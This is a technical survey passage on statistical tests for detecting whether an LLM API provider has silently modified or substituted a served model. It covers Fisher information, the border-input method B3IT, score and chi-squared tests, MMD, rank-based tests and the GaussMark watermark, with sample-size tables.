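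*The Generalized Chernoff-Stein Lemma, Applications and Examples* (2025) extends the Chernoff–Stein lemma to correlated observations by using the divergence between the distributions of the whole sequence instead of n times the divergence of one sample. This approach also suits the tokens of a response, since each token depends on those before it. The auditor can treat the whole response as one sample and get its divergence by adding up the average divergence at each position, given the preceding text. Treating a 500-token response as 500 independent draws from a single distribution would give the wrong variance and therefore the wrong threshold.

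## Choosing prompts and temperature to make changes visible

An auditor can't choose the modification Δ but can choose the query, which affects the Fisher matrix F. The number of samples needed is inversely proportional to ΔᵀFΔ, so a query that makes ΔᵀFΔ a hundred times larger needs a hundredth as many. In *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs*, Chauvin and colleagues work out which prompts and sampling settings make ΔᵀFΔ large for the first token of a response, then build an audit method that needs only the returned text.

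### The signal-to-noise ratio of a query

Before a language model assigns probabilities, it computes a raw score, or logit, for every token. The serving software divides the logits by a number called the temperature, τ, and converts the results with the softmax function:

p_i = exp(z_i/τ) / Σ_j exp(z_j/τ),

where z_i is the logit of token i. Many services let the user set the temperature. Lowering it moves probability towards the tokens with the highest logits, and at temperature 0 the software simply takes the top token.

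Chauvin and colleagues write a modification as a step of length ε along a direction h in the space of weights. They define a signal-to-noise ratio,

SNR²(h) = hᵀ(JᵀF⁻¹J)h,

where J is again the Jacobian of the token probabilities with respect to the weights. For small changes and many samples (the regime of local asymptotic normality), they prove that the miss rate of the best test approaches

Φ(z_α − √(n ε² SNR²(h))).

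This is the earlier power formula with ε²SNR²(h) in place of ΔᵀFΔ.

Their paper uses F for a different matrix, diag(p) − ppᵀ, which is the covariance matrix of one sampled token, with one token left out because the probabilities sum to one. This is the inverse of the Fisher matrix of the token distribution, so F⁻¹ in their formula is the matrix written earlier as I(p), and JᵀF⁻¹J is the F in ΔᵀFΔ.

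The softmax function makes the ratio simpler. Let J_z be the matrix of rates at which the logits change with the weights, so that v = J_z h lists how fast each logit moves along h. The log-probability of token i is z_i/τ minus a term common to all tokens, and it changes at the rate (v_i − v̄)/τ, where v̄ is the average of v under the token probabilities. This rate is the score along h, and its variance is the Fisher information:

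SNR²(h) = (1/τ²) Σ p_i (v_i − v̄)².

Chauvin and colleagues write the same quantity as (1/τ²) hᵀJ_zᵀΣJ_z h, with Σ = diag(p) − ppᵀ for the full vocabulary. The ratio is zero if a modification raises every logit equally, because softmax cancels the shift. A modification that moves some logits relative to others is easy to detect only if the sampled tokens include ones whose logits it moves.

### What happens at low temperature

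Lowering the temperature has two opposing effects. The factor 1/τ² grows, which helps the auditor. But probability also concentrates on the top tokens, so the variance of v depends on fewer of them.

If a single token has the highest logit, lowering the temperature makes the probability of every other token fall exponentially in 1/τ, much faster than 1/τ² grows. Chauvin and colleagues prove that the signal-to-noise ratio then goes to zero. The served model returns the same token before and after a small modification. If two or more tokens tie for the highest logit, the probability stays spread evenly over them as the temperature falls, so the variance of v settles at a fixed value and the ratio grows without limit. Chauvin and colleagues call this contrast a phase transition, and the prompts that produce such a tie are the border inputs.

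Suppose that only two tokens can follow a prompt and that a modification shifts the gap between their logits by 0.01. The Fisher information about the gap is p(1 − p)/τ². With false alarms and misses at 5% each, the auditor needs these numbers of samples:

| Gap before the change | τ = 1 | τ = 0.4 | τ = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (a tie) | 433,000 | 69,000 | 4,300 |
| 0.1 | 434,000 | 70,000 | 5,500 |
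| 1 | 550,000 | 247,000 | 24 million |

At temperature 1, the choice of prompt makes little difference. At 0.1, the tied prompt needs a hundredth as many samples as it does at 1, while the prompt with a gap of 1 needs over forty times as many. A prompt with a gap of 0.1 needs only about a quarter more samples than a tied one at this temperature, so the tie doesn't have to be exact. For a gap that isn't zero, the best temperature is the gap divided by about 2.4.

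The small-change formula stops working once the temperature is as low as the shift. At τ = 0.01, the shift moves the probability of one of the tied tokens from 0.50 to 0.73, and about 45 samples are enough to detect it. At temperatures even closer to zero, the modified model always returns the token that the shift favours. The unmodified model would return that token five times in a row with probability 1/32, so five samples are enough to detect the same modification that required 433,000 samples at temperature 1.

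The theorem doesn't cover modifications that move all the tied logits by the same amount, because the tie survives and the auditor sees no change. Chauvin and colleagues show that a randomly chosen direction of weight change avoids this exception with probability one, because the model's last layer can move each logit separately. But real modifications aren't random directions, and a deliberate one could preserve the tie. Near temperature 0, a prompt with a two-way tie measures only the difference between two logits. The model may have billions of weights, and any change to them that preserves this difference is invisible on that prompt.

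### Where ties come from

Chauvin and colleagues find many ties, even though two real numbers are almost never exactly equal. They suggest rounding and noise as causes. In bfloat16, a common 16-bit number format, the available values between 16 and 32 are 0.125 apart, so logits of 20.01 and 20.04 both become 20. Noise also makes logits fluctuate between identical requests, so when two tokens are nearly tied, either can come out on top.

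Both causes also limit how sensitive a border input can be. The theorem assumes that logits change smoothly with the weights, but rounding can erase a shift of 0.01. Noise acts like a temperature that the auditor can't lower. If noise moves the gap between two tied logits by about 0.05 (one standard deviation) from one request to the next, a shift of 0.01 changes the odds at temperature 0 from 50:50 to about 58:42. Detecting this change takes roughly 430 samples instead of five.

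### Border input tracking

The audit method, Black-Box Border Input Tracking (B3IT), has two stages. The auditor runs the search stage once, then repeats the detection stage as often as they like.

In the search stage, the auditor sends many very short prompts, usually a single token each, at the lowest temperature the service allows. The auditor sends each prompt three times and keeps those that return more than one distinct first token. Three tries reveal an even two-way tie with probability 3/4. Chauvin and colleagues calculate that a fourth try would be worth the extra requests only if more than 75% of the candidates were border inputs. On the commercial endpoints they searched, the share ranged from zero to more than half, and it was below 75% on nearly all of them. The auditor then samples each border input many more times (50 in their experiments) to record which tokens it produces.

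In the detection stage, the auditor samples the border inputs again and compares the tokens. The simplest rule is to report a change if any token appears in only one of the two sets of samples. For a two-way tie that collapses to one token, this rule is close to the best possible. With n samples from each model, its two error rates add up to at most 5 × 2⁻ⁿ, and Chauvin and colleagues prove that no rule can get the sum below half of 2⁻ⁿ.

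The rule needs enough samples in the detection stage. Chauvin and colleagues use five border inputs in their experiments, with three new samples each. If every tie is even and two-way, an unmodified model returns the same token three times with probability 1/4, so across five prompts the rule would raise a false alarm 76% of the time. Eight samples per prompt would bring that below 4%. Instead of using this rule, they compute the total variation distance between the old and new samples on each prompt, average it over the prompts, and compare the average with a threshold.

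### Results on TinyChange

Chauvin and colleagues built a benchmark called TinyChange for their earlier paper on log-probabilities, to measure how small a change a detector can find. It takes an open-weight model and produces variants that differ from it by graded amounts. Some variants are fine-tuned for between 1 and 512 steps, with one conversation per step. The fine-tuning either updates all the weights or uses LoRA, a method that trains a small add-on to them. The conversations are ordinary exchanges between users and GPT-4, which makes the changes hard to detect because the models already write in a similar way. Other variants have a fraction of their weights set to zero, or random noise added to every weight.

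In the earlier paper, LoRA variants were the hardest for every detection method to detect. One step of ordinary fine-tuning moved the weights of a small Qwen model by a Euclidean distance of 1.3 × 10⁻⁵, and one step of LoRA moved them about 3,000 times less. Chauvin and colleagues treat this distance as a proxy for difficulty. It is probably a fair proxy here because both kinds of training use the same data, though distance is a poor guide in general.

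To test B3IT, they extended the benchmark to nine models of up to 9 billion parameters and to much smaller changes. Among 20,000 short prompts per model, they found 105 to 1,182 border inputs. They scored each detector by ROC AUC, the same ranking probability as in their earlier comparison. B3IT reached 0.9 for $2.2 a year, assuming hourly tests at the prices of OpenAI's GPT-4.1. For the same money, the best competing black-box method, a version of Model Equality Testing run at temperature 0, reached 0.61. It needed $67 a year to reach 0.88. After a single step of fine-tuning, B3IT still scored 0.87. Log-probability tracking, which needs grey-box access, did slightly better overall.

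These scores average over all possible thresholds, so they don't give the power at any particular false-alarm rate. In an hourly audit, which runs 8,760 tests a year, even a 1% false-alarm rate would produce about 88 false alarms. The TinyChange variants come from ordinary training steps, pruning and random noise, which tend to disturb logits everywhere, and none is an attempt to avoid detection. The benchmark is therefore good evidence about accidental or routine changes but provides little evidence about a modification that someone has confined to a few prompts.

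### Results on commercial services

Chauvin and colleagues also searched for border inputs on 131 commercial endpoints, covering 78 models from 34 providers. With up to 1,000 prompts, they found at least one border input on 73% of the endpoints. Doubling the number of prompts raised this to 76%, and paying for extra reasoning tokens for models that would not answer without them raised it to 78%. They left out endpoints with an average price above $0.50 per million tokens, which excludes many of the most capable models.

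Whether a prompt is a border input depends on the model and partly on how a provider serves it. A prompt that was a border input on one endpoint had 2.4 times the usual odds of being one on another provider's endpoint for the same model. Between different models, the odds were 1.07 times the usual, which is almost no relationship. In a separate search, Claude Sonnet 4.5 had dozens of border inputs on Anthropic's own service, but none turned up in nearly 15,000 requests to the same model on Amazon Bedrock.

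An auditor therefore has to search each endpoint separately and can only compare it with its own past. This is a disadvantage if the endpoint was already running the wrong model when the audit began. *KBF* (2026), which proposes a different black-box audit, leaves B3IT out of its comparison for a related reason. *KBF* deals with relays, which pass users' requests on to other companies' models. Relays change their suppliers and settings so often that their past behaviour is a poor baseline.

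For the monitoring trial, Chauvin and colleagues used an earlier set of 93 endpoints, of which 53 had at least one border input. They tested those 53 once a day for 23 days and found lasting changes on eight. One is explained by the provider Together AI's announcement on January 29, 2026, that it was redirecting requests for Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.3 to Ministral-3-14B, a different model with twice as many parameters. Two more, both on endpoints for DeepSeek-V3, may reflect a similar swap. Nobody has confirmed the other five or knows how many changes the trial missed.

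The trial probably missed small changes more often than large ones. Chauvin and colleagues counted a change when the average total variation distance stayed below 0.5 for at least four days and then above 0.5 for at least four more. With three samples from an even two-way tie, the distance averages about 0.25 if nothing has changed. If every tie collapses onto one of its two original tokens, the average is about 0.5, the threshold itself. Only new tokens, which are more likely after a change of model, push it well above that. Monitoring these endpoints hourly would have cost an average of $0.52 per endpoint per year, so an auditor could afford many more samples and a lower threshold.

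### Limits of testing the first token

The theory covers only the first token of a response. Tokens within a response depend on one another, and Chauvin and colleagues leave longer outputs to future work. A first-token test can miss a change that affects only later tokens. As Chauvin and colleagues point out in an earlier paper, a provider could shorten responses at busy times by making the end-of-text token more likely, and this need not affect how a response begins.

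The method also depends on the provider returning the first token cheaply. In September 2025, OpenAI began requiring at least 16 output tokens for GPT-4.1 requests made through OpenRouter, a marketplace for models. At the same prices, this would raise the annual cost from $2.2 to about $26. Reasoning models are a bigger problem because their first token belongs to a reasoning trace that the user may never see. Amazon Bedrock hid the trace for two of the 131 endpoints, so B3IT could not run on them. Accordingly, Chauvin and colleagues write in the abstract on the conference website that border inputs are easy to find on "non-reasoning" endpoints.

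Many services behave differently at a temperature of exactly 0 than they do as the temperature approaches 0, which is the case the theorem describes. Chauvin's *Cheaply detecting changes in LLM APIs* plots the number of requests needed to find a border input across 93 endpoints. The curves approach a limit as the temperature falls, but the curve for temperature 0 does not match it. The research paper suggests that providers hard-code special behaviour at 0, though Chauvin doubts in the post that this should cause such a jump. Tie-breaking may be part of the answer. At a very low positive temperature, the software picks at random between exactly tied tokens. At 0 it typically takes whichever comes first in the vocabulary, so an exact tie would look like a single top token unless noise disturbed it. An auditor can guard against this by also searching at a small positive temperature.

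### Comparing responses to nearby prompts

A fingerprint is a set of measurements that shows whether one model derives from another, usually to protect copyright. In *Reading Between the Lines*, Shao, Chen and colleagues (2026) use Fisher information to argue that the auditor should send groups of nearly identical prompts and compare how the response changes within each group, because the gradient of a model's output with respect to its input carries more information about the weights than the output does.

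Their proof concerns a single unit of a neural network, Y = f(WX + K), with input X, weight W, constant K and a non-linear function f. They assume that X is normally distributed with mean zero and variance σ². WX + K is then normal with mean K and variance W²σ², and its Fisher information about W is 2/W². The output Y is a function of WX + K, so by the data-processing inequality its Fisher information about W is at most 2/W².

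The gradient is D = W f′(WX + K). To first order this is c₁W + c₂W²X, where c₁ and c₂ are the first and second derivatives of f at K. It is also normal, but both its mean and its variance depend on W, and its Fisher information is

c₁²/(W⁴c₂²σ²) + 8/W².

This is at least four times the limit for Y.

The calculation is correct under its assumptions, but those assumptions don't match an audit. All the randomness in the theorem comes from an input that the observer doesn't see, whereas an auditor writes the prompt. If the observer of this single unit knew X and K, and f were invertible, one observation of Y would determine W exactly (unless X were zero), and the gradient would add no information. Random token sampling is the noise that hampers a black-box auditor, and the theorem leaves it out.

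A black-box auditor also can't observe the gradient and has to estimate it from outputs. The estimate can't contain more information than those outputs, by the data-processing inequality used in the proof. Any advantage must come from the choice of prompts, or from how the comparison removes irrelevant variation, such as a difference in style that affects every response equally.

The ZeroPrint method starts from two pieces of unfinished computer code. It makes four variants of each by replacing three words with similar ones, then sends each of the ten prompts 20 times, for 200 queries in all. A separate model converts the prompts and responses to lists of 768 numbers, and a regression estimates how changes in the prompt affect the response. The result is a matrix of nearly 590,000 entries, estimated from four differences for each piece of code. The regression can produce an answer only because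 it penalises large entries, so the matrix is at best a rough summary of the true gradient.

On a benchmark of 149 models descended from seven originals, ZeroPrint scored an AUC of 0.720. The next best black-box method, TRAP, scored 0.712, a difference within the margin of error, and a white-box method scored 0.896. ZeroPrint did better where false accusations must be rare, identifying 37% of the related pairs at a false-positive rate of 1%, compared with 33% for Model Equality Testing and 23% for TRAP. Comparing nearby prompts seems useful in practice, since the AUC rose to 0.778 with 14 variants per prompt. Han, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *SetPrint*, also compare how responses change when the prompt changes, and report better results than earlier methods of this type on the same benchmark. These results support the choice of queries but don't confirm the theorem.

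A fingerprint is poorly suited to an auditor looking for small modifications because it is meant to stay the same when someone fine-tunes or disguises a model. When Shao and colleagues added random noise to a model's logits, the fingerprint's correlation with the original stayed between 0.87 and 0.90. A border input is useful to the auditor because such changes alter its output.

### Covering more than one direction

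Each border input measures so little of the weight space that an auditor needs several, and has to decide how to divide the samples among them. Statisticians call this problem optimal experimental design. The audit distribution π determines the averaged Fisher matrix F_π. A matrix can be large in some directions and small in others, so there are several reasonable definitions of the best one.

T-optimality maximises the trace of the Fisher information matrix F, which is the total information over all parameters. For a change Δ of fixed size in a random direction, this maximises the average of ΔᵀFΔ. E-optimality maximises the smallest eigenvalue, which is the information about the direction that the audit measures worst. D-optimality is a compromise that maximises the determinant, and so minimises the volume of the region of parameter values that fit the data.

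The criteria can lead to completely different choices of prompts. Suppose a model has two parameters and the auditor has two prompts. Each sample from prompt A carries 100 units of Fisher information about the first parameter and none about the second. Each sample from prompt B carries 1 unit about the second and none about the first. The table shows the total number of samples needed to detect a change of 0.01 in either parameter, again with error rates of 5%.

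| Criterion | Share of samples on prompt A | First parameter | Second parameter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total information (T) | 100% | 1,080 | never detected |
| Determinant (D) | 50% | 2,160 | 216,000 |
| Least-informed direction (E) | 1% | 109,000 | 109,000 |

Maximising total information puts every sample on the most sensitive prompt, so the auditor cannot detect changes to the second parameter. Maximising information in the least-informed direction avoids this, but the easy change then takes a hundred times as many samples to detect. An auditor who mainly expects routine updates, which affect many parameters at once, loses little by maximising total information, but one who suspects a deliberate modification has more reason to accept the extra samples and guard against the worst case.

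B3IT has no explicit design criterion. It keeps whichever prompts are sensitive, regardless of the directions they measure, which is closer in spirit to maximising total information. Its results still show that variety helps. Ten samples from each of five border inputs worked better than fifty samples from one, as expected if some modifications leave a particular tie almost intact.

An older method for image classifiers, *VerIDeep* (He, Zhang and Lee, 2018), made coverage an explicit goal. A customer uploads a neural network to a cloud service and keeps a copy. The customer uses the copy to adjust ordinary images until the network's output is as sensitive as possible to its weights, and later sends the images to the service to see whether the outputs still match. Selecting images for sensitivity alone could yield many that test the same weights. The method therefore chooses a set of images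 that together activate as many neurons as possible, since a weight that feeds an inactive neuron has no effect on the output. He, Zhang and Lee report detecting over 99% of the modifications they tried with fewer than ten queries. So few are enough in large part because a classifier's output involves no random sampling.

No practical audit of a language model can cover every direction in weight space. The number of independent directions that the first token after a prompt can carry information about is at most one less than the vocabulary size. With a vocabulary of 100,000, a thousand prompts cover at most 100 million directions, but a small model has a billion weights. The smallest eigenvalue of F_π is therefore zero whichever thousand prompts the auditor picks, so E-optimality gives good and bad audits the same score. An auditor who has the reference weights can instead apply the criterion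 to a list of the modifications that would matter most. They compute ΔᵀF(x)Δ for each modification on each candidate prompt, then divide the samples among the prompts to make the hardest modification on the list as easy to detect as possible.

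## Testing when the auditor does not know what was changed

The sample sizes so far apply when the auditor knows which modification to test for. The auditor rarely knows whether a provider has rounded the weights, fine-tuned them or replaced the whole model. A test that can catch any of these has to respond to differences in many directions. It also picks up random noise from all those directions, so a change has to be larger for the test to detect it.

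### The score test for a known direction

Suppose the auditor knows the direction of the weight change Δ. Let S be the sum of the scores of n samples, computed at the reference weights. The score test, which C. R. Rao introduced in 1948, uses the statistic

T = ΔᵀS / √(nΔᵀFΔ).

Under the reference model, S has mean zero and covariance nF, so T has mean zero and variance one. After the change, the mean of S is about nFΔ, so the mean of T is about √(nΔᵀFΔ). This mean equals the separation d of the most powerful test, so the score test does equally well for small changes. Doubling Δ in the formula leaves T the same, so the auditor needs to know only the direction of the change, not its size. For false alarm and miss rates of 5% each, nΔᵀFΔ has to reach 10.8.

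An auditor who guesses the wrong direction of change needs more samples. If φ is the angle between the guessed and true directions, measured with the Fisher matrix, the separation is multiplied by cos φ and the required number of samples by 1/cos²φ. At 60 degrees, the auditor needs four times as many samples. At 90 degrees, the test detects the change no more often than it raises a false alarm, however many samples the auditor uses.

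### The chi-squared test for an unknown direction

Now suppose the auditor knows only that Δ lies somewhere in a space of k dimensions, none of them a null direction. The chi-squared test uses the whole of S:

W = SᵀF⁻¹S / n.

In coordinates where F is the identity matrix, S/√n is a list of k independent numbers, each roughly standard normal under the reference model. W is the sum of their squares. Each square has mean 1 and variance 2, so W has mean k and variance 2k.

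A modification shifts the k numbers by amounts whose squares add up to nΔᵀFΔ. This raises the mean of W to k + nΔᵀFΔ and its variance to 2k + 4nΔᵀFΔ. The auditor therefore has to recognise a rise of nΔᵀFΔ against noise of about √(2k). Ignoring the growth in the variance, the requirement is

nΔᵀFΔ ≈ (z_α + z_β)√(2k).

For k = 1,000, √(2k) is 44.7 and the required signal is 147, roughly 14 times the 10.8 required for the score test. A more exact calculation gives 158. The table shows how the requirement grows as k increases and gives the number of samples needed to detect a change with ΔᵀFΔ = 0.0004, such as the shift from 0.50 to 0.51.

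| What the auditor knows | Required nΔᵀFΔ | Samples |
|---|---|---|
| The direction | 10.8 | 27,000 |
| The direction, but not its sign | 13.0 | 32,000 |
| A space of 100 dimensions | 57 | 142,000 |
| A space of 1,000 dimensions | 158 | 395,000 |
| A space of 1 million dimensions | 4,660 | 11.7 million |

No test avoids this penalty if all directions are equally plausible. The likelihood ratio, averaged over all directions with the same ΔᵀFΔ, depends on the samples only through W and increases with W. The chi-squared test therefore has the highest average power, by the Neyman–Pearson lemma.

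However, partial knowledge helps a lot. In 1,000 dimensions, a score test along a guessed direction beats the chi-squared test if the guess is within about 75 degrees of the true direction. An auditor with a list of 1,000 specific candidates can run a score test for each, with a false-alarm rate of 5% divided by 1,000. The required signal is then 30.6, which is less than three times the minimum because the auditor tests only the listed candidates and not every combination of them. These tests may miss a modification that is not close to anything on the list.

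### Large vocabularies

The same penalty applies to an auditor who compares the frequencies of d possible outcomes and will accept any difference as evidence. Karl Pearson's chi-squared statistic, Σ(Nᵢ − npᵢ)²/(npᵢ), compares the observed count Nᵢ of each outcome with its expected count npᵢ. It is a case of W with k = d − 1, and its signal per sample is the chi-squared divergence. If the total variation distance is ε, the absolute differences in probability add up to 2ε, and the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality puts the divergence at 4ε² or more. Setting 4nε² equal to 3.29√(2d) gives

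n ≈ 1.2 √d/ε².

Pearson's statistic is unreliable when many expected counts are tiny, but corrected versions need on the order of √d/ε² samples for any reference distribution. Liam Paninski proved in 2008 that, for a uniform reference, no test can reduce this number by more than a constant factor.

Meta's Llama 3 has a vocabulary of d = 128,256 tokens. Detecting an unknown change of total variation distance ε = 0.1 in the distribution of a single token takes on the order of √d/ε² samples, or about 36,000. An auditor who knew which event's probability had gone from 0.50 to 0.60 would need about 270. If the auditor has only samples from the reference model, a further term of order d^(2/3)/ε^(4/3) applies, or about 55,000 samples from each model. For whole responses of 50 tokens, d is more than 10²⁵⁵ and √d more than 10¹²⁷, so no audit can test for every possible change in such responses.

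These are worst cases, in which the probability is spread over the entire vocabulary. A language model usually concentrates the probability on a few tokens. If it were spread over 20 tokens, √d/ε² would be about 450.

The auditor can also keep d small by asking questions with few possible answers. Miao, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Is Your LLM Relay Serving What It Claims?*, ask a model to pick at random from a short list of letters, numbers or colours, because models differ in which choices they favour. They test each question separately and combine the p-values (the probability of a result at least this extreme if nothing has changed), giving most weight to the smallest, which suits a change that affects only some of the questions. They report high detection rates for complete replacement across 240 pairs of models, using five questions and 250 requests. Altered system prompts or sampling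 settings also trigger the test for some models, and the test cannot distinguish these from a replacement.

### GaussMark, a change with a secret direction

A watermark is a hidden signal that lets a company recognise text from its own model. Block, Rakhlin and Sekhari (2025), in *GaussMark*, put the signal in the weights. The company draws a random vector ξ, the key, from a normal distribution with variance σ² in every direction, and adds it to the weights of a single layer. In their experiments, that layer has 25 million to 58 million weights. To test a text y, the company computes

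ψ = ξᵀ∇log P_θ(y | x) / (σ‖∇log P_θ(y | x)‖),

where θ is the original weights and x the prompt. The numerator is the score of the text along the key. Block and colleagues derive it as the first-order approximation to a log-likelihood ratio, which makes it a score test for a known direction.

The denominator differs from that of an ordinary score test, whose threshold is correct only if unmodified samples come from the reference model. A watermark detector also needs correct error rates on text by people and by other models. GaussMark achieves this by taking its randomness from the key, ξ. If a text is independent of ξ, so is its gradient, and the component of ξ along the gradient is normal with variance σ². This makes ψ exactly standard normal, whoever wrote the text.

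In *OpenStamp*, which proposes a rival watermark, Bakshi, Rastogi and Pruthi (2026) tested GaussMark on 200-token texts with a false-positive rate of 1%. The test detected 84.6% of the texts from Llama-2-7B and 74.6% of those from Mistral-7B. Paraphrasing by another model reduced these rates to 55% and 41%. Rounding the watermarked weights to 4 bits hardly changed the original rates, presumably because rounding errors point in directions unrelated to the key. For the same reason, the key-holder's test would not help detect the rounding.

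*Making Open-Source Text LLM Watermarks Durable Against Merging* (2026) reports 89% detection at the same false-positive rate for Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, falling to about 34% when the watermarked model is merged in equal parts with another. The power formula predicts a similar fall, from 89% to 29%, because averaging the weights roughly halves ξ and therefore the separation.

Detecting a change is much harder without the key, but still possible. Log-probabilities provide better evidence than benchmark scores. On school mathematics problems, Block and colleagues' watermarked Llama-3.1-8B scored 61.1% and the original 63.0%, with standard errors of 1.3 points. On 1,000 ordinary texts, watermarking raised the model's average loss from 2.171 to 2.233 nats per token. That rise is about three standard errors, although the researchers call it essentially no difference and it may not matter to users.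 An auditor who could obtain log-probabilities on fixed texts would therefore have good evidence of a change. For the two other models, the rise was about 0.02 nats, or roughly one standard error.

An auditor who has only the text would have to consider changes in all 58 million dimensions. According to the chi-squared formula, the auditor would then need about 3,300 times the key-holder's signal, which means thousands of 200-token texts where the key-holder needs one. The true number is probably lower, because a large network's Fisher information is concentrated in a small share of its directions. Block and colleagues don't prove that a test without the key must fail, though such proofs exist for some backdoors with secret keys.

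### Model Equality Testing

An auditor with no direction in mind can reduce the dimension penalty by comparing only some features of the responses. The test that Gao and colleagues use, maximum mean discrepancy (MMD), compares the average similarity of responses within each model's sample with the average similarity between the two samples:

MMD = E[k(y, y′)] + E[k(z, z′)] − 2E[k(y, z)].

Here y and y′ are reference responses, z and z′ are responses from the served model, and k is a kernel, which measures similarity. The researchers' preferred kernel counts the positions at which two responses to the same prompt have the same token. To find the threshold, the auditor can shuffle the responses between the two samples many times and recompute the statistic each time. The test needs only text from both models, so the auditor can use stored samples instead of the reference weights.

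With this kernel, the expected MMD for a prompt simplifies to

Σ_t Σ_v [P_t(v) − Q_t(v)]²,

where P_t(v) and Q_t(v) are the probabilities that the two models put token v at position t. The test therefore compares token frequencies position by position and ignores how tokens combine. If the reference model answers "yes yes" or "no no" with equal probability and the modified model answers "yes no" or "no yes", every position is still evenly split and the MMD is zero. The formula also doesn't divide by the token's probability. A rise from 0.01 to 0.02 adds as much to the statistic as a rise from 0.50 to 0.51, though it carries about sixteen times the evidence.

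Giving up this information helps when samples are small. Gao and colleagues also tried a kernel that counts only identical responses. It can detect any difference in principle, but a few hundred long responses may include no duplicates. This kernel and the classical frequency tests lost power rapidly as responses grew from 1 token to 50, while the position-by-position test kept most of its power.

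With 25 prompts and 10 responses per prompt from each model, the position-by-position test had a median power of 77.4% against watermarking and three degrees of rounding, at a false-alarm rate of 5%. It was much weaker against the mildest rounding, from 32 bits to 16. Commercial services often return characters instead of tokens, which makes detection harder. When the test compared characters, it always detected a 4-bit version of Llama-3.1-8B, but its power was 32% against a watermark and 7% against an 8-bit version. It always detected replacement by a model from another family, and it detected replacement by a closely related model about three times in four.

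*Real Money, Fake Models* (2026), a study of unofficial resellers of commercial models, applied the test to eight model configurations. It warns that passing the test does not certify faithful service, because the test covers only the responses it compares.

### The rank-based uniformity test

*Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test* scores each response by the average log-rank of its tokens, where a token's rank is its position in the reference model's ordering of likely next tokens. The auditor sends a prompt once to the service and 100 times to a local copy of the reference model, then computes the percentile r of the served response's score among the 100 local scores, breaking ties at random.

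If the two models are the same, the percentiles from many prompts are spread evenly between 0 and 1. The Cramér–von Mises statistic measures how far they depart from this:

ω² = 1/(12n) + Σ [(2i − 1)/(2n) − r₍ᵢ₎]²,

where r₍ᵢ₎ is the i-th smallest of the n percentiles. This test needs only text from the service, but it requires the reference weights, so it works only for models whose weights the auditor has. Its advantage is that it needs just one request per prompt and can use ordinary user questions, which a provider would find hard to recognise as an audit.

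The test misses any modification that leaves the distribution of average log-rank unchanged. Pooling the percentiles also lets opposite shifts cancel. If a modification makes responses more surprising on half of the prompts and less surprising on the other half, and the two shifts mirror each other, the pooled percentiles can still be uniform.

The paper compares the test with MMD when the provider sends only a share of requests to the modified model. The table gives the power averaged over all shares from 0 to 1, with 100 requests per audit and a false-alarm rate of 5%. A test that ignored the responses would have a power of 0.05.

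| Reference model | Rank test, 4-bit | MMD, 4-bit | Rank test, 8-bit | MMD, 8-bit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-9B | 0.39 | 0.21 | 0.05 | 0.04 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 0.64 | 0.63 | 0.13 | 0.16 |
| Mistral-7B | 0.59 | 0.50 | 0.05 | 0.09 |

The rank test did better on the 4-bit versions, while neither test reliably detected the 8-bit ones. The size of the change explains much of this. In the simplest rounding scheme, going from 8 bits to 4 makes the steps about 16 times wider, so Δ grows about 16 times and ΔᵀFΔ about 256 times. The rank test averaged 0.86 to 0.90 against hidden system prompts that switch off a model's safety training, and MMD averaged 0.75 to 0.82. The rank test also detected fine-tuning on 500 examples within the first pass through the data.

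In this comparison, both tests used the same number of paid requests, but the rank test used 10,000 local responses per audit as reference data and MMD used about 100. An auditor with the weights can generate local responses cheaply, so using more of them is a real advantage of the rank test, but the comparison doesn't show that ranks are a better statistic.

On one commercial endpoint for Mistral-7B, MMD detected a change every time and the rank test 19% of the time. The service left out the space at the start of each response, which shifted every character by one position. After the researchers restored the space, MMD's rate fell to 21%. MMD's original result was correct under a strict null hypothesis, since the output did differ, but few auditors would want to be alerted to a missing space.

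### Cai and colleagues' comparison

Cai, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *Are You Getting What You Pay For?*, compared a wider range of methods, mostly on models rounded to 8 bits. They trained text classifiers on 10,000 responses from each version of four models. The classifiers were right between 48.7% and 51.7% of the time, no better than guessing. In earlier work, the same kind of classifier had told different models apart with about 98% accuracy.

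Asking a model to identify itself revealed at most its family and developer, and a system prompt could make it give a false answer. Rounding barely changed benchmark scores. Llama-3-70B scored 78.2% on a broad knowledge test before rounding and 77.8% after, and the rounded version scored higher on a set of difficult science questions.

The power of Model Equality Testing stayed below 20% on 8-bit versions of three smaller models. It was higher on two 70-billion-parameter models, but fell to about the false-alarm rate when only 20% of responses came from the rounded version. Gao and colleagues reported a much higher median power of 77.4%, but that median also covers watermarking and 4-bit rounding. All three groups of researchers found low power on 8-bit versions of small models.

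Cai and colleagues conclude that log-probabilities are the strongest evidence available without special hardware, but many providers do not return them. Comparing the text generated at temperature 0 is no substitute, because across 100 prompts the responses from commercial services never exactly matched those from a local copy of the same model.

### Choosing a test and checking the choice

The best test depends on what the auditor can specify in advance. An auditor of an open-weight model who suspects 4-bit rounding can make a 4-bit copy and compute the log-likelihood ratio of the returned text under the two sets of weights. This is the Neyman–Pearson test if the copy matches the provider's version and the sampling settings are known, and it needs only text from the service. Bakshi and colleagues found that such a likelihood ratio also detected watermarks better than the watermarks' own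 tests. However, the auditor has to calibrate the ratio's threshold on unmodified samples.

If the auditor has the reference weights but no candidate modification, the rank test makes good use of a small number of paid requests. Without the weights, MMD on stored responses or a set of questions with few possible answers is more practical. An auditor can also combine a targeted test with a general one, running each at a 2.5% false-alarm rate to keep the total within 5%. The targeted test then needs only about 20% more samples than it would at 5%, and the general test may catch a modification the auditor did not foresee.

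A different statistic is needed when a provider diverts only a small share of requests to another model. Most responses are then genuine, so averaging over all of them dilutes the evidence from the few very unusual ones. *API-TAIL* instead adjusts the temperature to fit the whole batch, then counts the responses whose surprisal is more than three standard deviations above its expected value under the reference model. When 10% of 200 short requests to a Gemma model went to a cheaper relative, this count had a power of 0.89. The rank test and MMD both had a power of zero, partly because the researchers had raised all the thresholds to allow for legitimate settings.

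An auditor can discover such a mismatch before the audit only by planting changes. The auditor runs the whole procedure on both modified and unmodified copies of the model, with the planned number of samples, and counts how often it reports a change. For example, *Which Model Is Actually Serving You?* (2026) planted a 4-bit version of a small model and also compared two runs of the 16-bit original. The method reported a difference between the identical runs at most 3% of the time, below the 5% it allows for false positives. Whether the method detected rounding depended on both the prompts and the model.

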